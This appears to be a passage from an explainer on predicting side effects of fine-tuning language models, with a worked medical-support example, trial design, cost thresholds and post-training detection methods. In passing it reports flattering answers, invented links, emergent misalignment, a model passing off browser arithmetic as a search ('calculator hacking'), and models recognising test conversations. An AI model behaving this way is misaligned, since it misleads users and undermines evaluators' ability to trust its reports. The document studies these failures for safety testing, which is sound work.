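The researchers also used the method to find chosen answers that complied with unsafe requests. They predicted that DPO would therefore weaken the model's safeguards, and safety tests confirmed this. With the more specific version, they found pairs that favored flattering replies to speculative physics questions and extra links in answers on sensitive topics. Both behaviors increased after training, and nearly all the links were invented.

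The 90% figure is not comparable with the AUROC of 0.80 on AlignmentForecastBench because it describes changes in features, not the chance of a particular failure, and comes from one model and one dataset. The researchers also measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the figure does not show how well the method predicts behavior on unfamiliar prompts. The method requires access to the model's activations, as does Data2Behavior, which adds the data's average to the base model. Chen and colleagues could not have used either method on closed models such as GPT-4.1.

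Bhalla and colleagues could not always prevent a side effect they knew about in advance. They tried to suppress four of the specific behaviors during training, including the flattery about physics and the invented links. Their best interventions reduced the behaviors on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the links.

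## Turning forecasts into tests and a decision

Suppose a company has a customer-support model with 8 billion parameters and open weights. It plans to fine-tune the model on 5,000 medical conversations so the model can answer questions about health products. The company has a list of 400 behaviors it wants to preserve, such as following formatting instructions and telling a customer with chest pain to call an ambulance. Its reviewers have time to test only 40 of them closely.

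The case is invented, but real medical fine-tunes have side effects. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), standard fine-tuning on medical data lowered the average score on three general tests from 86.1 to 81.3. Tang and colleagues point out that when a question needs both a new ability and an old one, losing either can ruin the answer. For example, when a customer asks about a drug in Spanish, the model needs to know about the drug and still understand Spanish.

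### Choosing the forecasts

The choice of method depends mainly on what the company has access to.

| Available to the company | Possible forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The conversations | A language model reads them and scores each possible failure | The probabilities need correcting with past outcomes |
| The base model's weights | Gradients and representations, computed for the conversations and for each behavior | Each behavior needs its own score or direction |
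| Records of earlier fine-tunes | How often each behavior changed before | The ranking is the same for every dataset |
| A short trial as well as records | Seed examples, or the probit line between domains | Some training has to come first |

This company has all four and starts with its records. In those records, a typical fine-tune disturbs 20 of the 400 behaviors, a base rate of 5%. A language model reading the training data flagged 40% of the behaviors that training later disturbed and 5% of the others, also according to the records. For the medical data, the company should therefore expect flags on 8 of the 20 disturbed behaviors and 19 of the other 380. The probability that a flagged behavior is a real side effect is 8/27, or about 30%.

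That gives 27 behaviors to test. The company fills the other 13 places in its top 40 with the unflagged behaviors that earlier fine-tunes disturbed most often. If 2 of those 13 are real side effects, the top 40 contains 10 of the 20 real side effects, a recall of 50%.

This is slightly optimistic. The best forecaster that Chen and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.80. If the scores of disturbed and undisturbed behaviors follow bell curves of equal width, a forecaster with that AUROC would put about 42% of the disturbed behaviors in the top 40.

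### Dividing the 40 tests

Testing 40 behaviors chosen at random would find $40 \times 20/400 = 2$ side effects on average, while testing the top 40 would find 10. The company could also test the top 30 and choose the last 10 at random from the other 370. The top 30, made up of the 27 flagged behaviors and 3 unflagged ones, contain about 8.5 side effects. The remaining 11.5 are among the 370, so the random tests would find $10 \times 11.5/370 \approx 0.3$ more. The total would be about 8.8, or 1.2 fewer than with 40 ranked tests.

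In return, the company can check the ranking. Suppose the medical data also disturb 60 behaviors ranked near the bottom. The table shows the average number of side effects found in each case.

| Tests | Ranking works, 20 side effects | Ranking no better than chance, 20 side effects | 60 more side effects near the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 random | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 40 ranked | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 30 ranked, 10 random | 8.8 | 2 | 10.4 |

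With 40 ranked tests, the company finds 10 side effects whether or not the other 60 exist, so it can't detect those 60. With 10 random tests, it has an 89% chance of finding at least one side effect outside the top 30 and finds about two on average. Each one it finds adds about 37 to its estimate of the number of side effects among the 370.

Ten clean results are weaker evidence, because ten random tests would miss every change about 5% of the time even if a quarter of the 370 had changed. Random testing is also a poor way to find the last few side effects. If the ranking works as expected, the ten tests have a 73% chance of finding none.

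Random tests from the list can't find a failure that isn't on it. Few people would think to check whether a nutrition model still answers "Hello, world!" with a greeting. The company can replace one of the ten random tests with an open comparison, in which reviewers read the old and new models' replies to 300 randomly chosen support messages. A failure that affects 1% of replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The swap reduces the expected number of listed failures found by only 0.03.

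### Go ahead, run a trial or change the data

The company can use the ranking to choose what to test, but it needs a probability to decide whether to train. Let $p$ be the chance that the full fine-tune has a side effect serious enough to block or undo its release. Six of the company's 30 earlier fine-tunes had such a side effect, so the company starts with $p = 20\%$. If it had only a language model's ranking, it would first need a calibrated forecast.

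The company estimates that:

- a serious side effect costs $L$ = \$200,000 in repairs, delays and harm to customers
- changing the data costs $D$ = \$30,000 and removes the problem
- a trial costs $T$ = \$4,000, detects a share $s$ = 80% of serious side effects, and gives a false alarm in a share $f$ = 10% of harmless cases

After an alarm, the company changes the data. The table shows the expected cost of each choice in thousands of dollars.

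| Choice | Expected cost | $p$ = 2% | $p$ = 20% | $p$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | $pL$ | 4.0 | 40.0 | 100.0 |
| Run a trial | $T + p[sD + (1-s)L] + (1-p)fD$ | 8.2 | 19.2 | 37.5 |
| Change the data now | $D$ | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

Going ahead costs least when $p$ is below 5%, changing the data at once costs least when it is above 38%, and running a trial is best in between. Six failures in 30 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 10% to 37%. That whole range lies between the two thresholds, so the company should run a trial.

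The weakest assumption is that changing the data works. In the OLMo 3 study, removing the examples that seemed responsible for a behavior usually made no clear difference. If the change works only half the time, the two thresholds rise to 12% and 56%. Because 20% lies between them, the company should still run a trial.

### Running the trial

With batches of 32, one pass through the 5,000 conversations takes about 156 steps. The company plans a trial on 500 randomly chosen conversations, which takes about 16:

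1. Start from the same base model and use the full run's settings. Many recipes lower the learning rate gradually to zero. The trial should follow the full run's schedule and stop early, because squeezing the whole schedule into 16 steps would lower the rate ten times as fast.
2. Train a control on 500 ordinary support conversations in the same format.
3. Repeat both runs with a second seed.
4. Save several checkpoints. Test each on a few broad skills, the ten behaviors with the highest forecasts, and a set of seed examples like those Jin and Ren used to estimate the rest of a forgetting matrix.
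5. Compare the results with both the base model and the control.

The learning rate can matter more than anything in the data. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools with two combinations of learning rate and batch size. The gentler combination scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on old skills. They also repeated an experiment from *Retaining by Doing* in which supervised fine-tuning had caused severe forgetting. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning taught the model as much as reinforcement learning did and caused essentially no forgetting. A forecast based on a trial at one learning rate can therefore be wrong for a full run at another.

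Neither the size of the weight change nor the training loss clearly separated the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others. (The measures did not include the KL divergence from the base model, which predicted forgetting well in *RL's Razor*.) The trial therefore has to include tests of old skills.

Joshi and colleagues suggest a way to search for better settings:

1. Use the smallest batch size and try a learning rate in the middle of the range.
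2. If the average score on old skills falls by more than 2 points, try lower rates. Otherwise, try higher ones. Keep halving the range until no untested rates remain in it.
3. Of the settings tried, choose the one with the highest sum of new-task gain and change in old skills.
4. Try the next larger batch size at that learning rate, and continue the search only if the sum improves.

On runs that were already complete, this rule needed results from four settings per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for science questions and tool use, and came within 2.7 points of the best sum for bar-exam questions. But tuning the settings cannot always avoid the trade-off. On the bar exam, ordinary fine-tuning gained 23.3 points while old skills fell by 9.9. Limiting that drop to 2 points reduced the gain to 7.3.

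Testing can also take less work. Scores on different old skills tended to fall together, so Joshi and colleagues looked for groups of three tests that could replace all nine. They chose general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts because scores on these three were enough to pick the right settings for the science task. For the other two tasks, using these three tests led to the same settings as using all nine. Three tests can be enough to compare settings, but they can't show which of 400 behaviors has changed.

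Most of the damage appeared when the model had to write an answer, while multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. The support model should therefore write full replies in the trial.

### What a trial can miss

Severe forgetting began early in Joshi's experiments, so a short trial has a good chance of revealing it. Misalignment can come later, as Schreiber and Goldstein found with insecure code. Even a trial that makes a full pass through the data may be too short if the company later trains for longer. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), constraining some of the model's internal features prevented misalignment for one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued.

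A small sample can also leave out the examples that matter. If 25 of the 5,000 conversations contain dangerous advice, a random 500 will include 2.5 of them on average, and none 7% of the time. If a language model has flagged suspicious conversations, the company can run a second trial that includes every flagged one. This trial exaggerates their effect, so it can serve as a stress test but not as an estimate of the final rate.

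Tests on a smaller model can also mislead because their results can depend on the learning rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, pretrained small models to find out which datasets would work best for larger ones. In one comparison, slightly increasing the learning rate reversed the order of two datasets. Across 23 datasets, the small models' ranking matched the larger model's much better when the small models used a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, with a rank correlation above 0.95.

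Larger steps bring in curvature, which can affect each dataset differently. The company could use a tiny learning rate to compare two versions of its medical data, but it should not estimate side effects this way, because a tiny learning rate would hide the damage that the real one causes. The experiments also measured loss after pretraining, in models of up to 1 billion parameters, not the side effects of fine-tuning.

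Suppose the company's trial lowers scores on old skills by 6 points at the planned learning rate but by only 1 point at a third of that rate, and the medical score is almost the same at both rates. None of the ten high-risk behaviors changes more than it does in the control. The company uses the lower rate to train on all 5,000 conversations, then runs its 40 tests.

### Looking for unlisted changes inside the model

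After training, the company can also compare the two models' internal features. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, developed a method for this and presented it at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The paper's subtitle begins with "Predicting The Side Effects", but MNEME needs the finished model, so it detects side effects after training. It works as follows:

1. Run the base model and the changed model on the same general text, about 200 million tokens, and record their activations at one layer.
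2. Train a *cross-coder*, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes both models' activations with one shared set of roughly 100,000 features.
3. Measure whether each feature has become stronger or weaker in the changed model.
4. Have a language model describe each feature, using the passages that activate it most.
5. Match the descriptions to school subjects or harmful behaviors.

The method needs neither the training data nor a list of behaviors, so it could reveal changes missing from the company's list. Kassem and colleagues tested it on three kinds of intervention. As a baseline, they asked GPT-4o to guess the side effects from the subject of the training.

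| Intervention | What MNEME had to identify | MNEME's accuracy | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning weapons knowledge (three models) | Subjects with lower scores | 92–98% | Much lower |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | Subjects with lower scores | 92.2% | 46.2% |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | Harmful behaviors | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on ten examples of absolute obedience | Harmful behaviors | 82.2% | 37.1% |
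| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions | Harmful behaviors | 92.9% | 94.1% |

The paper's introduction gives different figures: up to 95% for unlearning, 85% for ordinary fine-tuning and 50% for emergent misalignment.

The last three rows are weaker evidence than they seem. In each, MNEME's precision was 100% and its accuracy equaled its recall. This can happen only if every item in the test was a real change, so flagging everything would have scored 100%. The results therefore do not show how often MNEME would flag a behavior that had not changed. For ordinary instructions, GPT-4o did slightly better without looking inside the model.

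General text may also contain too few examples of a specialized subject to reveal a change in how the model handles it. The medical company should add some of its own support conversations to the text and treat MNEME's findings as suggestions for further tests.

### Replaying conversations before release

A changed feature does not show how often customers will see a failure. To estimate that, the company can replay old conversations with the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this approach at OpenAI:

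1. Choose recent conversations at random and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Use fixed instructions for a judge model to count the known kinds. Their frequency is the forecast.
5. After release, count them again in real conversations and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. They fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing the results, although the model was already in use. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

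OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5.

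For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. As with forecasts from training data, the previous rate is hard to improve on when little has changed.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real system. Without those differences, the largest error for any kind of misbehavior would have been a factor of about 2.5.

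Replayed conversations are useful partly because they don't look like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all of the standard test material. Companies without recent conversations of their own can use public ones, but with less accuracy. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with the public WildChat dataset, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

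The method cannot replace tests for rare disasters. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If the medical company replays 20,000 conversations, a failure that affects one reply in 10,000 will appear twice on average, with a 14% chance of not appearing at all. The company's old conversations also contain few medical questions, since the old model did not answer them. The company therefore adds 500 medical conversations that it kept out of training, and counts failures in them separately.

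Before training, the company decided not to release the model if more than 10 of its 20,000 replies to support messages discouraged a customer from seeing a doctor. The old model gives 4 such replies and the new one gives 30. Even if the simulation has doubled the true rate, the new model would still give 15, which is over the limit. The company holds back the release and rewrites the training answers that play down symptoms, because rewriting had more reliable effects than deletion in Luo and colleagues' experiments. It then repeats the fine-tuning and the tests.
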